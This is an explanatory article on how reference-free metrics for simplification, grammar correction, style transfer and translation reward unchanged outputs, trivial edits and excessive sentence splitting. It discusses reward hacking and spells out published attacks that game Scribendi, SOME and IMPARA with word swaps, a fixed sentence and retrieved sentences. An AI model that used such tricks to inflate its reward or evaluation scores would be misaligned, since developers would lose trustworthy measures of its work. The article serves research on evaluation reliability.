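# Reference-free scores that reward doing less: unchanged outputs, minimal edits and excessive sentence splitting

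## What is a reference-free score, and how can it reward doing less?

A reference-free score is an automatic measure of how good computer-written text is, computed without a reference, which is a model answer written by a person. Researchers use such scores on systems that turn one text into another, for example by translating it, correcting its grammar or putting it into simpler words. The original text is called the source, and the text the system produces is called the output.

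These scores take few resources to run, and on ordinary systems they often agree well with human judges. But on some of them, a system can score highly while doing almost nothing. Depending on the score, it may only have to return the source unchanged, change one word, add a few full stops or stop writing early.

### The tasks, and the trouble with references

Text simplification rewrites a text to make it easier to read while keeping its main idea and as much of its meaning as possible. Grammatical error correction fixes mistakes in a sentence, such as a wrong tense or a misspelling. Style transfer changes the manner of a text but keeps its content, such as by turning an abusive comment into a civil one. Translation expresses the meaning of a text in another language. A related task is answering a question using passages that a search has found.

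Human judgment is the preferred way to evaluate a simplification (Alva-Manchego, Scarton and Specia, 2021, *The (Un)Suitability of Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Text Simplification*), but it is expensive to collect after each change a developer makes to a model. The traditional substitute is to collect references once and measure how closely each output resembles them. BLEU, the best-known measure of this kind, counts the short runs of words that an output shares with a reference.

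Somebody still has to write the references, and good ones are scarce. Simplification researchers long relied on 100,000 sentences from the English Wikipedia that software had paired with sentences from the Simple English Wikipedia. *Reference-less Quality Estimation of Text Simplification Systems* (Martin, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier work that found many of the "simplified" sentences were no simpler than their partners or had nothing to do with them.

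Even when references are written carefully, there are never enough of them. In *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, Choshen and Abend (2018) asked crowd workers to correct 52 sentences by language learners, none longer than 15 words, and to change only what needed changing. From the variety of the answers, they estimated that the sentences had an average of about 1,350 valid corrections each, most of them rare. Even with 20 references per sentence, far more than usual, a hypothetical corrector that always gave a valid correction and chose among them as people do would exactly match a reference only about half the time.

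A reference can also settle something the source leaves open. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) gives the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected." The proposal could be either man's. If the translator who wrote the reference decided it was Mohan's, a system that keeps the ambiguity may score lower even though its translation is faithful to the source.

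### What a score compares, and what it is meant to measure

A reference-based automatic score compares the output with a reference. There are two kinds of reference-free score. Source-based scores compare the output with the source, and output-only scores use only the output.

Source-based scoring is easy in simplification because the source and output are in the same language. A researcher can compute BLEU with the source in place of the reference. Style transfer researchers do the same. *Text Style Transfer* (2024), an introductory overview, describes overlap with the source as the usual proxy for preserved content, since matching references are often unavailable. Translation needs a different method, such as a model trained on human ratings to predict a grade from the source and output together.

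Output-only scores include readability formulas, which are based on the length of sentences and words, and perplexity, which measures how far a text departs from what a language model would predict. Evaluators often take low perplexity as a sign of fluent writing.

Many scores combine these elements. Scribendi, a score for error correction, gives a point when the output has lower perplexity than the source and still resembles it on the surface. Other scores use the source, output and reference together, but it is hard to tell from the list of inputs which one matters. Gain and colleagues tested this on COMET, a widely used translation score, by taking good translations and replacing either the source or the reference with an unrelated one. The wrong reference lowered the score more than ten times as much as the wrong source did. They think this is backwards, because a translation has to be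 faithful to the source. In their view, source-based scoring is the proper way to judge a translation's meaning, and not just a fallback for people without references.

Whatever a score compares, its makers usually have one of three qualities in mind:

- Meaning preservation is the degree to which the output says what the source says. Translation researchers call it adequacy.
- Fluency covers whether the output is grammatical and natural.
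- Achievement of the task depends on the task. It is simplicity for a simplifier, correctness for a corrector and the right style for style transfer.

The labels vary slightly by field. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025), a nine-language benchmark for removing toxicity from text, lists style accuracy, content preservation and fluency, while Martin and colleagues list grammaticality, meaning preservation and simplicity. In translation, preserving the meaning is most of the task.

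Fluency, meaning preservation and simplicity require different evidence. A reader can judge fluency largely from the output alone, but needs to know the original meaning to judge whether the output preserved it. Martin and colleagues found a similar division among automatic measures when they compared about 60 of them with human labels on simplified sentences. Word overlap with the source best matched the labels for meaning preservation. For simplicity, the best measures were counts of words, characters or syllables per sentence in the output, which beat the established readability formulas.

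There are good reasons to use these measures. But overlap with the original sentence rises when a system changes less, and simplifying a sentence normally requires changing it.

### A measuring instrument and a target

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality someone wants. Word overlap is a proxy for preserved meaning, and sentence length is a proxy for simplicity. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) is a survey of the field organised by which proxy each score uses.

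How far to trust a proxy depends on how people use it. Reference-free scores are good at ranking systems that were built to correct grammar. One such score, SOME, ranked 14 of these systems almost exactly as human judges did, with a rank correlation above 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2025), in *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction*, cite that figure and point out the assumption behind it, that every output compared is a reasonable attempt at the task. They dropped that assumption and built systems solely to get high scores. Their system for Scribendi changed only the first word of a learner's question, "You will be interesting in this job?", from "You" to "What". The Scribendi score rose because perplexity fell slightly and the two sentences still looked alike. The edit left the learner's mistake, "interesting" for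 "interested", and changed the meaning of the question.

Few developers set out to cheat like this. More often, the problem arises when someone uses a score designed for comparing systems to build a system. Ito and colleagues list several such uses. Developers filter training data with reference-free scores, and they have a system write several candidate outputs and keep the one with the highest score. They also use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out different outputs and shifts towards those that earn more. Reference-free scores are convenient for these purposes because they work on any new text without a reference. But each use favours whatever scores high, including outputs that score high for a bad reason.

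Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call one consequence "metric interference" in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. When developers tune a translation system with a score and then evaluate it with the same score or a related one, the results look too good and agree less with human judgment. Developers commonly guard against this by using a different score for the final evaluation, but Pombal and colleagues found that this may not be enough if the two scores are related.

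Reward hacking occurs when a model in training raises its reward without achieving the quality its developers intended. The model does not need to plan this. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe how reward and quality typically rise together early in training. Stronger optimisation then pushes the model towards unusual outputs, of a kind little used in building the score, and for these outputs reward and quality diverge.

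Economists know the general problem as Goodhart's law. In the early 1970s the Bank of England found a fairly stable statistical relationship between the amount of money in the economy, incomes and interest rates, and used it to argue for a new way of controlling credit. The relationship broke down within a couple of years. Charles Goodhart, a Bank economist who had worked on it, remarked in a 1975 conference paper, "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", that such regularities tend to collapse once a government relies on them for control. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, identifies his as the first to mention the law.

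The best-known version of Goodhart's law is later and broader than the original: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. In *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) argue that machine learning is especially prone to this problem because a standard definition of learning is improvement on some performance measure, which makes the measure a target from the start.

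A reference-free score can be unreliable even when nobody trains on it. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) argues that such scores favour systems that resemble the model inside the score. But a bias that changes a ranking only slightly can become the main thing a model learns when the score is its reward.

### Four cheap outputs

Suppose that a system has to simplify this sentence:

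> The committee rejected the proposal because the costs were high, and the members asked the mayor to write a new plan before the summer.

Here are four things it could return without much effort.

| Shortcut | Output |
|---|---|
| Copy | The committee rejected the proposal because the costs were high, and the members asked the mayor to write a new plan before the summer. |
| Swap | The committee rejected the plan because the costs were high, and the members asked the mayor to write a new plan before the summer. |
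| Split | The committee rejected the proposal. Because the costs were high. And the members asked the mayor to write a new plan before the summer. |
| Cut | The committee rejected the proposal. |

The copy gets the highest possible score for overlap with the source, because it has the same words in the same order. It is also exactly as fluent as the source, which in this case is well written. Only a simplicity score would show that the text has not been simplified.

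The swap replaces "proposal" with "plan" and leaves the other 23 words unchanged, so its overlap with the source stays high. It could also raise a score like Scribendi if the language model assigns "plan" a higher probability than "proposal". This simplification is harmless, even mildly helpful. But replacing "rejected" with "approved" would leave just as many words unchanged, and it would reverse the committee's decision.

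The split can raise an output-only score that depends on sentence length, because it turns one 24-word sentence into three that average eight words. It barely lowers word overlap, since every word is still there. A fluency score might drop a little because "Because the costs were high" is not a complete sentence.

The cut does well on any score that favours short outputs, and the remaining text is grammatical. A readability formula that also counts syllables may not improve, since three of the five remaining words are long. The cut could still do well on a source-based score that checks only whether the source supports the output, because the source does support the remaining text. A score that also measures how much of the source remains would fall sharply.

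Human judges are less likely than a reference-free score to reward a cut. The data that Martin and colleagues used includes a sentence about Ratko Mladic, a Bosnian Serb commander who evaded capture for years before his arrest near Belgrade. A simplification system kept only the part about evading capture. Annotators rated the result good for grammar, acceptable for simplicity and bad for meaning, and the pair's overall grade was bad.

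The split looks the least like a shortcut, because human editors also split long sentences when they simplify. The same data includes a successful split. The source sentence reports that three people were arrested and have been taken to a police station. The output splits it at the "and" and repeats "All three" to give the second half a subject. Annotators marked it good on every quality.

The split in the committee example keeps the same 24 words in the same order. Any hard words are still hard, and the reader has to connect the costs to the decision across a full stop. Only the punctuation has changed, and that is enough to change the score. Mechanical splitting counts as doing less, even though the output is as long as the source, because none of the wording has been reconsidered.

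A version in which somebody has done that work might read: "The plan cost too much, so the committee turned it down. It asked the mayor to write a new one before the summer." This version gives the reason before the decision and replaces "rejected the proposal" with the plainer "turned it down". But its sentences have 11 and 12 words, so a score based only on average sentence length ranks it below the mechanical split. A score based on word overlap with the source also ranks it lower.

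## Why does an unchanged output score so well?

Many source-based scores measure how similar the output is to the source, so an unchanged output gets the highest possible score by definition. On these scores, no system can beat the copy baseline, which returns every source unchanged.

### The argument

Write x for the source, y for the output and sim(x, y) for their similarity. Suppose that the similarity is highest when the two texts are identical:

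> sim(x, y) ≤ sim(x, x) for every possible output y

Then the copy, y = x, gets the top score on every sentence, so a real system can at best tie with its average on any test set.

Changing x to y lowers the score by sim(x, x) − sim(x, y), which is never negative. If only identical texts reach the maximum, every edit lowers the score, including the edits that the task requires. The formula doesn't include the reason for a change, so correcting a misspelling can lower the score as much as introducing one.

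Some measures treat certain different wordings as equal. Under those measures, some edits don't lower the score, but none raises it above the unchanged output's score.

This argument also applies beyond text. Suppose someone asks an image editor to turn a red car blue and leave the rest of the photograph alone. One way to check that the rest is unchanged is to average the pixel differences between the new picture and the original. The untouched photograph scores zero, the best possible result, even though the car is still red. A correct edit scores worse because it has to change the car's pixels.

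The argument depends on an unchanged output getting the maximum score. This is true by construction for word overlap, and under a condition for measures that compare the structure of two meanings. For learned models, someone has to test it.

### Word overlap

For each run length from one to four words, BLEU measures the share of runs in the output that also occur in the comparison text. The score, usually reported on a scale from 0 to 100, is the geometric mean of the four shares, with a deduction if the output is shorter than the comparison text. If the comparison text is the source, an unchanged copy matches every run and scores 100.

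The committee sentence gives an idea of what edits cost. These figures ignore punctuation and capital letters:

| Output | BLEU against the source |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100 |
| "rejected" becomes "approved" | 90 |
| "proposal" becomes "plan" | 88 |
| "The plan cost too much, so the committee turned it down. It asked the mayor to write a new one before the summer." | 33 |

Replacing one word breaks every run that contains it. "Rejected" appears in fewer four-word runs than "proposal" because it is close to the start of the sentence, so the edit that reverses the committee's decision scores slightly higher than the harmless one. The careful rewrite keeps the meaning but loses two thirds of the score.

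Style transfer researchers have published the copy baseline's results next to those of real systems. One standard exercise uses short reviews from the website Yelp. The system has to turn a negative review into a positive one, or the reverse, and keep the rest of the content. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Style Transformer*, used a sentiment classifier to check whether the style had changed, BLEU against the source to measure content, and perplexity to measure fluency. They also computed BLEU against human-written references. Some of their results on Yelp were:

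| System | Style accuracy | BLEU against the source | BLEU against the reference | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 3.8% | 100 | 23 | 41 |
| Style Transformer, version 1 | 93.7% | 45.3 | 17.1 | 90 |
| Style Transformer, version 2 | 87.7% | 54.9 | 20.3 | 73 |
| Retrieval only | 92.6% | 0.7 | 0.4 | 7 |

The unchanged copy fails to change the sentiment, as the task requires, but it still ranks first on content and has the second-lowest perplexity of the eleven systems in the full comparison. The retrieval system has the opposite fault, since it returns an existing sentence with the right sentiment but almost none of the source's words.

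The copy also beats every real system on BLEU against the reference, the best of which scored 20.3. People often make few changes when they rewrite, so comparing an output with a reference doesn't always reveal a copy. For the review "these two women are professionals", the human reference just adds "not", so all five of the copy's words appear in the reference even though the copy means the opposite.

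*The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* (Pang, 2019) reports the same pattern in a separate comparison on Yelp. Untouched sentences scored 31.4 BLEU against the references and the best system scored 22.5, although only 2.4% of the untouched sentences had the required sentiment. Pang suggested that either no system had yet improved on copying or BLEU alone is a poor measure of style transfer. The second explanation is far more plausible, since the system that scored 22.5 had changed the sentiment of 84% of its sentences.

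Both comparisons involve small models from 2019 or earlier, but researchers kept using this kind of score afterwards. *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 89 papers and found that BLEU against the source was the most common automatic measure of content. The review points out that this measure makes no allowance for words that must change to change the style. One attempt to check it against human judgment had found a high correlation, and another a low one. None of the 89 papers fully described its BLEU settings, which makes it hard to compare figures such as 23 and 31.4 for the same baseline.

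Dai and colleagues also trained a model that became a copy baseline. Their full training objective had two parts that rewarded the model for being able to reconstruct the source and one that rewarded the new style. When they removed the style part, the model soon began returning its input, and its style accuracy fell to 3.3%. They explain that copying is one of the best solutions to the remaining objective, and the easiest to reach.

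### Meaning structure

A score that compares meanings instead of words should penalize harmless edits less. Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Reference-less Measure of Faithfulness for Grammatical Error Correction*, designed one called USIM for corrected sentences. It compares a graph of the source with a graph of the correction, both drawn by a trained annotator or a parsing program following a scheme called UCCA. Each graph divides its text into scenes, which are actions, movements or states, and shows who or what takes part in them. The words are at the ends of the branches, and each edge is labeled with the role of the part below it.

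The comparison then has four steps:

1. Pair the words of the two texts, preferring words with similar spelling.
2. Pair the larger units of the graphs according to how many of their words belong together.
3. Count an edge as matched if the other graph has an edge with the same label that leads to the paired unit.
4. Compute precision (P), the matched share of the correction's edges, and recall (R), the matched share of the source's edges. USIM is their F-score, 2PR / (P + R).

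In Choshen and Abend's example, all seven edges of the learner's sentence have a match, but only seven of the correction's nine do. Precision is 7/9 and recall is 1, so the F-score is 0.875. Two identical graphs match on every edge, so they score 1.

Valid human corrections scored 0.92 on average when the same person annotated both the source and the correction, and 0.84 when different people did. A thorough rewrite would lose much more under BLEU. Some of the loss comes from disagreement between annotators, since two people's graphs of the same text agreed at only 0.83. An unchanged copy would therefore score about 0.83 if different people annotated the source and the copy, and would have no advantage over a valid correction. It scores 1 only if both texts receive the same graph.

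A parser normally guarantees this, since the same text produces the same graph each time, and using USIM on a large scale would require one. With automatic parsing, valid corrections scored 0.70 on one collection of learners' essays and between 0.72 and 0.78 on another. Parsing errors probably cause much of that shortfall, as the parser agrees with human annotators only at about 0.7. These errors make the copy look better by comparison, because an error in parsing an unchanged sentence appears on both sides and cancels out, while errors in parsing two different sentences mostly don't.

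USIM separates good changes from bad ones. One learner's sentence ends "work hard to get the iede". A human corrector changed the last word to "idea" and made several other improvements, and the result scored 0.71. A weak automatic system made fewer changes but ended the sentence with "work hard to get on", and its output scored 0.33. BLEU could easily have reversed this correct ranking. With a parser, though, the learner's original sentence would score 1 despite the misspelling. SAMSA, a simplification measure that also uses UCCA graphs, has a similar weakness when used without its term for sentence splitting.

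### Learned scores and the wrong language

An unchanged output should score badly in translation. Someone who needs a German text in English has no use for the original, and a human grader would mark an untranslated copy as a failure.

The reference-free scores in this field, which researchers call quality estimators, are models trained on human ratings. Their design doesn't require a copy to get the highest score, so the argument from the definition doesn't apply to them.

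He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, tested what happens in practice. They scored human translations into English, and then put the untranslated source in place of each translation and scored that. They used 1,000 German texts from a translation competition, WMT, and 100 Chinese passages from TED talks. COMET-QE, the reference-free version of COMET, gave these averages:

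| Data | Human translation | Untranslated source |
|---|---|---|
| WMT | 0.114 | 0.126 |
| TED talks | 0.062 | 0.073 |

The margins are small, but the copied source should have scored far below the translations. It did on the version of COMET that uses a reference, where the WMT translations averaged 0.531 and the copies −0.079.

According to He and colleagues, an unchanged output scores well because COMET-QE relies on a multilingual encoder and doesn't check the language of the output. An encoder converts text into lists of numbers, and a multilingual one tends to give similar numbers to sentences that mean the same thing in different languages. This makes it possible to compare a German sentence with an English one, but it also means that a German sentence paired with itself looks like an excellent match.

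The estimator's input also doesn't include the language the user asked for. It contains only a source and an output, so the same pair gets the same grade whether the user wanted English, French or Japanese. For this reason, *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) leaves CometKiwi, a newer reference-free score, out of an experiment on wrong-language output. An estimator could in principle still learn to give low grades to outputs in the source's own language, but it would need examples, and the paper notes that the training data usually consists of valid machine translations.

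Their experiment shows that using a reference only partly solves the problem. Reference-based COMET gave English-to-Russian translations an average score of 0.853. When they substituted Ukrainian translations of the same sentences, the average fell only to 0.797. Chinese translations scored 0.536, still above the 0.463 for random Russian sentences unrelated to the source.

COMET-QE is an old score, so it matters whether its successors have the same fault. Three of them, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX-24, are still used without references, for example in *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (November 2026), a study of how well AI translates memes.

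MetricX and xCOMET can give high scores to output in the wrong language. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an English sentence about gymnastics that was supposed to be translated into Chinese. An English paraphrase scored −3.08 on MetricX, whose scale runs from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). A Korean translation scored −2.36 on MetricX and 97.90 out of 100 on xCOMET. They also say that a quality estimator will give a perfect score to a source repeated word for word. When they evaluated their own systems, they used a language detector and gave the lowest possible score to any output in the wrong language, even though they also supplied references.

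Some current scores reward copying more than others. In *TAPO*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2026) used translation scores to train small language models that translate mathematics problems into English before solving them. They found that copying the problem word for word often scored highly on xCOMET. CometKiwi was harder to exploit, which is slightly surprising because it doesn't use a reference. Neither result shows how often a current score rates a copy above a good translation, but repeating He and colleagues' test with current scores would.

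### Overlap as a hidden cue

A learned score can also favour copying within a single language, even when its designers meant to measure something else. The clearest evidence comes from summarisation, where researchers want to know whether a summary is faithful, meaning that the article supports everything in it. Summaries can be extractive, reusing the article's own sentences or phrases, or abstractive, putting the content in new words.

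The extreme case is to submit the entire article as its own summary. He et al. tested this on the faithfulness version of BARTScore, which measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary given the article. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. Human-written summaries averaged −1.376, while the copied articles averaged −0.368. BARTScore averages over the words of the output, so the copy is not penalised for its length. Summing the word scores instead put the human summaries ahead, but a sum favours outputs that are too short.

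In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) studied two learned scores, FactCC and DAE, on more ordinary summaries. Both scores estimate whether an article supports a summary. The researchers compared them with a crude measure called density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from the article. Density doesn't distinguish a faithful summary from an unfaithful one that copies just as much. They call a measure like this a spurious correlate because it correlates with human judgment on the available data but wouldn't on a carefully built test.

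The data consisted of human faithfulness ratings for 16 summarisation systems. DAE had a correlation of 0.38 with the human ratings and 0.76 with density, a measure of how much a summary copies from its source. For FactCC, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.59. Both scores correlated much more strongly with copying than with the human ratings they were supposed to predict.

Copied text is usually faithful, which could explain part of this. Durmus and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Ladhak and others as showing that summaries with more overlap are more likely to be faithful. An accurate faithfulness score could therefore rise with density. But a system can then also raise its score by extracting more, without getting better at putting facts into its own words.

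To find out how much the scores knew beyond overlap, Durmus and colleagues had them decide which of two systems was more faithful:

| Score | Correct, all pairs of systems | Correct, faithful abstractive systems only |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81% | 40% |
| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| FactCC | 79% | 38% |

Across all pairs, the learned scores did about as well as density. The last column covers systems that rarely copied long passages and had human ratings above 4.5 out of 5. Overlap was of little use for comparing these systems because it was similarly low in all of them, and the learned scores did worse than chance. This group included the best abstractive summarisers of the time, which researchers most needed the scores to evaluate.

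A further experiment by Durmus and colleagues suggests that reliance on overlap caused the errors. They retrained a version of FactCC while penalising it for containing information about density. With the penalty, accuracy rose from 28% to 59% on the faithful abstractive systems and from 78% to 85% over all pairs.

### Is the copy's high score a mistake?

An unchanged output preserves the meaning of its source perfectly, so a measure of meaning preservation should arguably give it the highest score. The mistake would then be using that measure as the whole objective.

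He and colleagues accept something close to this for UniEval, which uses a language model to rate summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Replacing human-written summaries with the full articles raised the average of the four ratings from 0.864 to 0.920. They acknowledge that, strictly speaking, copying an article doesn't harm any of the four qualities, but they consider the overall score misleading because the article isn't a summary. Choshen and Abend likewise proposed using USIM alongside measures of grammaticality, which would catch the errors that a copy leaves in place.

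The reply is a good defence of USIM, but it works less well for the other scores. BLEU against the source scores the copy correctly but ranks other outputs unreliably, as when it places "approved" above a careful rewrite of the committee's decision. FactCC and DAE were built to measure factual consistency, but had trouble doing so when they could no longer use copying as a cue. COMET-QE is supposed to predict how human graders would rate a translation. No competent grader would prefer the German original to a correct English translation, so the original's high score is an error.

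The reply also implies a remedy, which is to add a second score for the task itself. Whether this is enough depends on how an evaluator combines the two scores. In the Yelp results from Dai and colleagues, the unchanged copy has a plain average of 51.9 across style accuracy and BLEU against the source, higher than four of the ten real systems.

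## Why does it pay to change as little as possible, with or without references?

An edit can fix a mistake, leave it in place or add a new one, and a system often can't predict which of these the score will reflect. Leaving the text unchanged is less risky, so it can be the sensible choice even when the score doesn't give unchanged output the top mark. Such a score can also reward a trivial edit as much as a thorough one.

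The trade-off fits in one line. Suppose that a successful edit earns 1 point, an unsuccessful one costs α points, and leaving the text alone earns u points on average. If the edit succeeds with probability q, editing pays when

> q − (1 − q)α > u

Scores differ in their values of α and u and in what they count as success. Grammatical error correction shows this well because its scores have simple rules and researchers have tried to cheat them.

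### Scribendi: a bet at even odds

Islam and Magnani (2021), in *Is this the end of the gold standard?*, built the Scribendi score from freely available tools. It measures perplexity with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and gives each sentence one of three values:

- +1 if the output has lower perplexity than the source and the two are at least 80% similar on the surface
- 0 if the output is identical to the source
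- −1 in every other case

Surface similarity is the higher of two scores. One compares the characters in order, and the other sorts the words first, so moving a phrase doesn't lower it. A system's total is the sum over all sentences.

In the formula, α is 1 and u is 0. Editing is worthwhile when q − (1 − q) > 0, that is, when the probability of success is above one half.

Success only requires perplexity to fall, by any amount and for any reason. Islam and Magnani chose this rule deliberately. In one of their examples, correcting "disease" to "diseases" cuts a sentence's perplexity from 149 to 81. In another, correcting "love" to "loves" cuts it from 53 to 44. Because the corrections are similar in kind, Islam and Magnani wanted them to receive the same score. They also saw no objective way to decide whether, say, a wrong tense matters more than a wrong verb ending.

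This is reasonable for comparing systems that are trying to correct grammar. But a system can earn the full point for a sentence with five mistakes by fixing just one of them. The other four corrections add nothing to the score and carry a small risk, because enough changes can push the similarity below 80% and turn +1 into −1.

The edit doesn't have to fix anything, either. And since GPT-2 is public, a system can compute its own score before it answers, which removes the gamble altogether. The attack that Goto and colleagues built in 2025 works like this:

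1. Hide the first word of the sentence and have BERT, another language model, propose 64 replacements.
2. Try them in order of probability, and return the first one that scores +1.
3. If none does, restore the word and repeat with the next one.
4. If no single swap works anywhere in the sentence, return the source and accept 0.

In the question "You will be interesting in this job?", replacing "You" with "What" lowered perplexity by only 1.5%, from 225.19 to 221.81, but earned the same point as a correction that nearly halves perplexity.

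The swaps scored a total of 4,179 points over 4,384 sentences from BEA-2019, a standard collection of student writing. The best of ten real systems scored 2,200. Since the procedure scores 0 on any sentence where it would otherwise lose points, its total implies that it found a swap that gained points for about 95% of the sentences.

Two parts of Scribendi's design work. The first is that an unchanged output gets 0, so a system can't win by copying everything. When Islam and Magnani scored 12 systems from a 2014 competition, the untouched source ranked near the middle, as it did with human judges, because some of the systems had made the text worse. The second is the similarity check, which gives −1 to "He He He He He He." as a correction of "He is going school." Another reference-free score, SOME, rated that output 0.87.

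Scribendi's accuracy on systems not built to exploit it is less certain than its inventors' results suggest. They reported a correlation of 0.951 with human judgments of those 12 systems. Maeda, Kaneko and Okazaki (2022), in *IMPARA*, tried to reproduce the figure and got 0.303, although the rank correlation fell less, to 0.729.

### SOME and IMPARA: scores that barely depend on the source

SOME combines three models that Yoshimura, Kaneko and colleagues (2020), in *SOME*, trained on human ratings of corrected sentences. The models for grammaticality and fluency receive only the output, while the one for meaning preservation also receives the source. In the version that Goto and colleagues attacked, the final score is

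> 0.55 × grammaticality + 0.43 × fluency + 0.02 × meaning preservation

Yoshimura and colleagues chose the weight on meaning by trying combinations of weights in steps of 0.01 and keeping the one that best reproduced human preferences between corrections. Meaning got a weight of 0.02, one step above the minimum they allowed. They explain that a corrected sentence shares most of its words with the source, so its meaning is usually intact whether the correction is good or bad. Most of their meaning ratings were 3 or higher out of 4.

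A quality that hardly varies between systems can't help to tell them apart, so a search for the best weights will give it little weight. The weight of 0.02 for meaning therefore reflects how little meaning varied in that collection of outputs, and doesn't show that meaning is unimportant. With a weight that low, a system that ignores meaning completely could still score well.

Goto and colleagues built one. They rated more than a million corrected sentences for grammaticality and fluency and picked the highest-scoring one, "The weather is mild." Their system returned it for every input. For the question about the job, the sentence scored 1.031 for grammaticality, 1.012 for fluency and 0.431 for meaning, giving a weighted total of 1.011. (The models can produce values slightly above 1.) Perfect preservation of meaning would have added only 0.011. The system averaged 1.013 over the collection,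 compared with 0.846 for the best real system.

The output "The weather is mild." replaces the whole sentence, so it is the opposite of a minimal edit. But it takes even less work than swapping a word, because the system can produce it without using its input.

IMPARA, the score that Maeda and colleagues proposed, has a similar weakness but a better safeguard against it. A quality model rates the output alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. A separate filter uses BERT to compare the source and output, and the score drops to 0 unless their similarity is above 0.9. Above that threshold, more similarity does not raise the score.

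Maeda and colleagues set the similarity threshold at 0.9 because that was higher than the similarity between any two corrected sentences in the data from the 2014 competition. Goto and colleagues searched a much larger pool of about 3.6 million sentences. For each source, they took the 256 nearest sentences and returned the one with the best IMPARA score. The question about the job became "I hope it will be a suitable job for me." Its similarity was 0.902, just above the threshold, and its quality rating was 0.935. The attack averaged 0.911 on IMPARA, against 0.763 for the best real system.

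### Does averaging the scores help?

Each of these attacks came first on the score it targeted and did badly on at least one other. Goto and colleagues therefore suggest using several scores together, as a short-term defence. They ranked 14 systems, including the ten real ones, on SOME, Scribendi and IMPARA, and averaged the three ranks. These are some of the results:

| System | SOME | Scribendi | IMPARA | Average rank (lower is better) |
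|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B, the best real system | 0.846 | 2,161 | 0.763 | 3.0 |
| Attack on IMPARA | 0.857 | −3,957 | 0.911 | 5.0 |
| Attack on Scribendi | 0.794 | 4,179 | 0.587 | 8.7 |
| Attack on SOME | 1.013 | −4,384 | 0.000 | 9.0 |
| GECToR-2024, a real system | 0.830 | 1,769 | 0.706 | 10.7 |

They conclude that the ensemble effectively lowers the attacks' rankings. It keeps them out of first place, but the attack on IMPARA still finishes fifth, ahead of six of the ten real systems. Someone using this ranking to choose a corrector would rate a program that returns somebody else's sentence above GECToR-2024, which actually corrects grammar.

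The attack on IMPARA had an average rank of 5 because it came first on IMPARA, second on SOME and twelfth on Scribendi. SOME offered little protection because it also depends almost entirely on the output. Scribendi gave the attack a total close to the lowest possible, but converting scores to ranks discards the size of a failure, so this near-total failure counted only as twelfth place.

A larger ensemble did better, ranking all three attacks below all ten real systems. It used nine scores, six of them from language models acting as judges, and compared systems sentence by sentence. But each attack targeted only one score. Goto and colleagues left attacks on several scores at once to future work, and a developer who trains on an average of scores is in effect running such an attack.

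### References that leave out most valid corrections

A human-written reference would expose all three tricks, since no competent corrector would change "You" to "What" here or write about the weather. But scoring against a reference also penalizes good corrections that its writer didn't choose. Choshen and Abend (2018) call this low coverage bias and show that it can make a system leave errors alone even when it is able to fix them.

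Suppose that a system suspects a phrase is wrong. Three probabilities matter:

- p_detect is the chance that the phrase really is wrong.
- p_correct is the chance that the system finds a valid correction.
- p_coverage is the chance that a valid correction appears among the references.

An edit earns its point only if it is both valid and listed, so q in the earlier formula is p_correct × p_coverage. Leaving the phrase alone earns the point if nothing was wrong with it, so u is 1 − p_detect. If failed edits carry no extra penalty, the system does better to leave the phrase alone when

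> p_correct × p_coverage < 1 − p_detect

Suppose a system is 70% sure that a phrase is wrong and has a 60% chance of correcting it properly. Leaving the phrase alone has an expected score of 0.3. Editing it would have an expected score of 0.6 if the references contained every valid correction. If they cover only 42% of them, that falls to 0.6 × 0.42 = 0.252, and the system should leave in place a phrase that it believes is probably wrong. Editing is the better choice only when the references cover more than half of the valid corrections.

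A penalty for failed edits strengthens the effect. If a failed edit loses as many points as a successful one gains, then α is 1, and even with complete references the edit is worth only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is still less than 0.3. Here the caution comes entirely from the penalty, so better references wouldn't remove it.

Error correction researchers use such a penalty on purpose. Their usual measure, F0.5, combines precision, the share of a system's edits that match a reference, with recall, the share of the reference's edits that the system made:

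> F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

F0.5 weights precision more heavily than recall. A system with precision 0.8 and recall 0.4 scores 0.67, and one with the figures reversed scores 0.44. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains that the standard tests consist of learners' writing and that their designers consider a wrong suggestion worse than a missed error. A system that never edits has zero recall and scores zero. The best policy under F0.5 is to make a few edits that are very likely to match the reference.

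References miss many valid corrections. Choshen and Abend estimate that a short sentence has about 1,350, including many that few people would write. When other annotators checked the corrections, they accepted even the rarest 78% of the time, which suggests that most rare corrections are not mistakes. About nine corrections per sentence had a frequency of 1% or more, and together these accounted for only 58% of the corrections people write.

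With two references per sentence, as in the standard 2014 test, Choshen and Abend's hypothetical perfect corrector scored only 0.42 on F0.5. Two real systems from 2016 scored higher because they made fewer changes and targeted mistakes with few possible corrections, although they were no better than people at correcting English.

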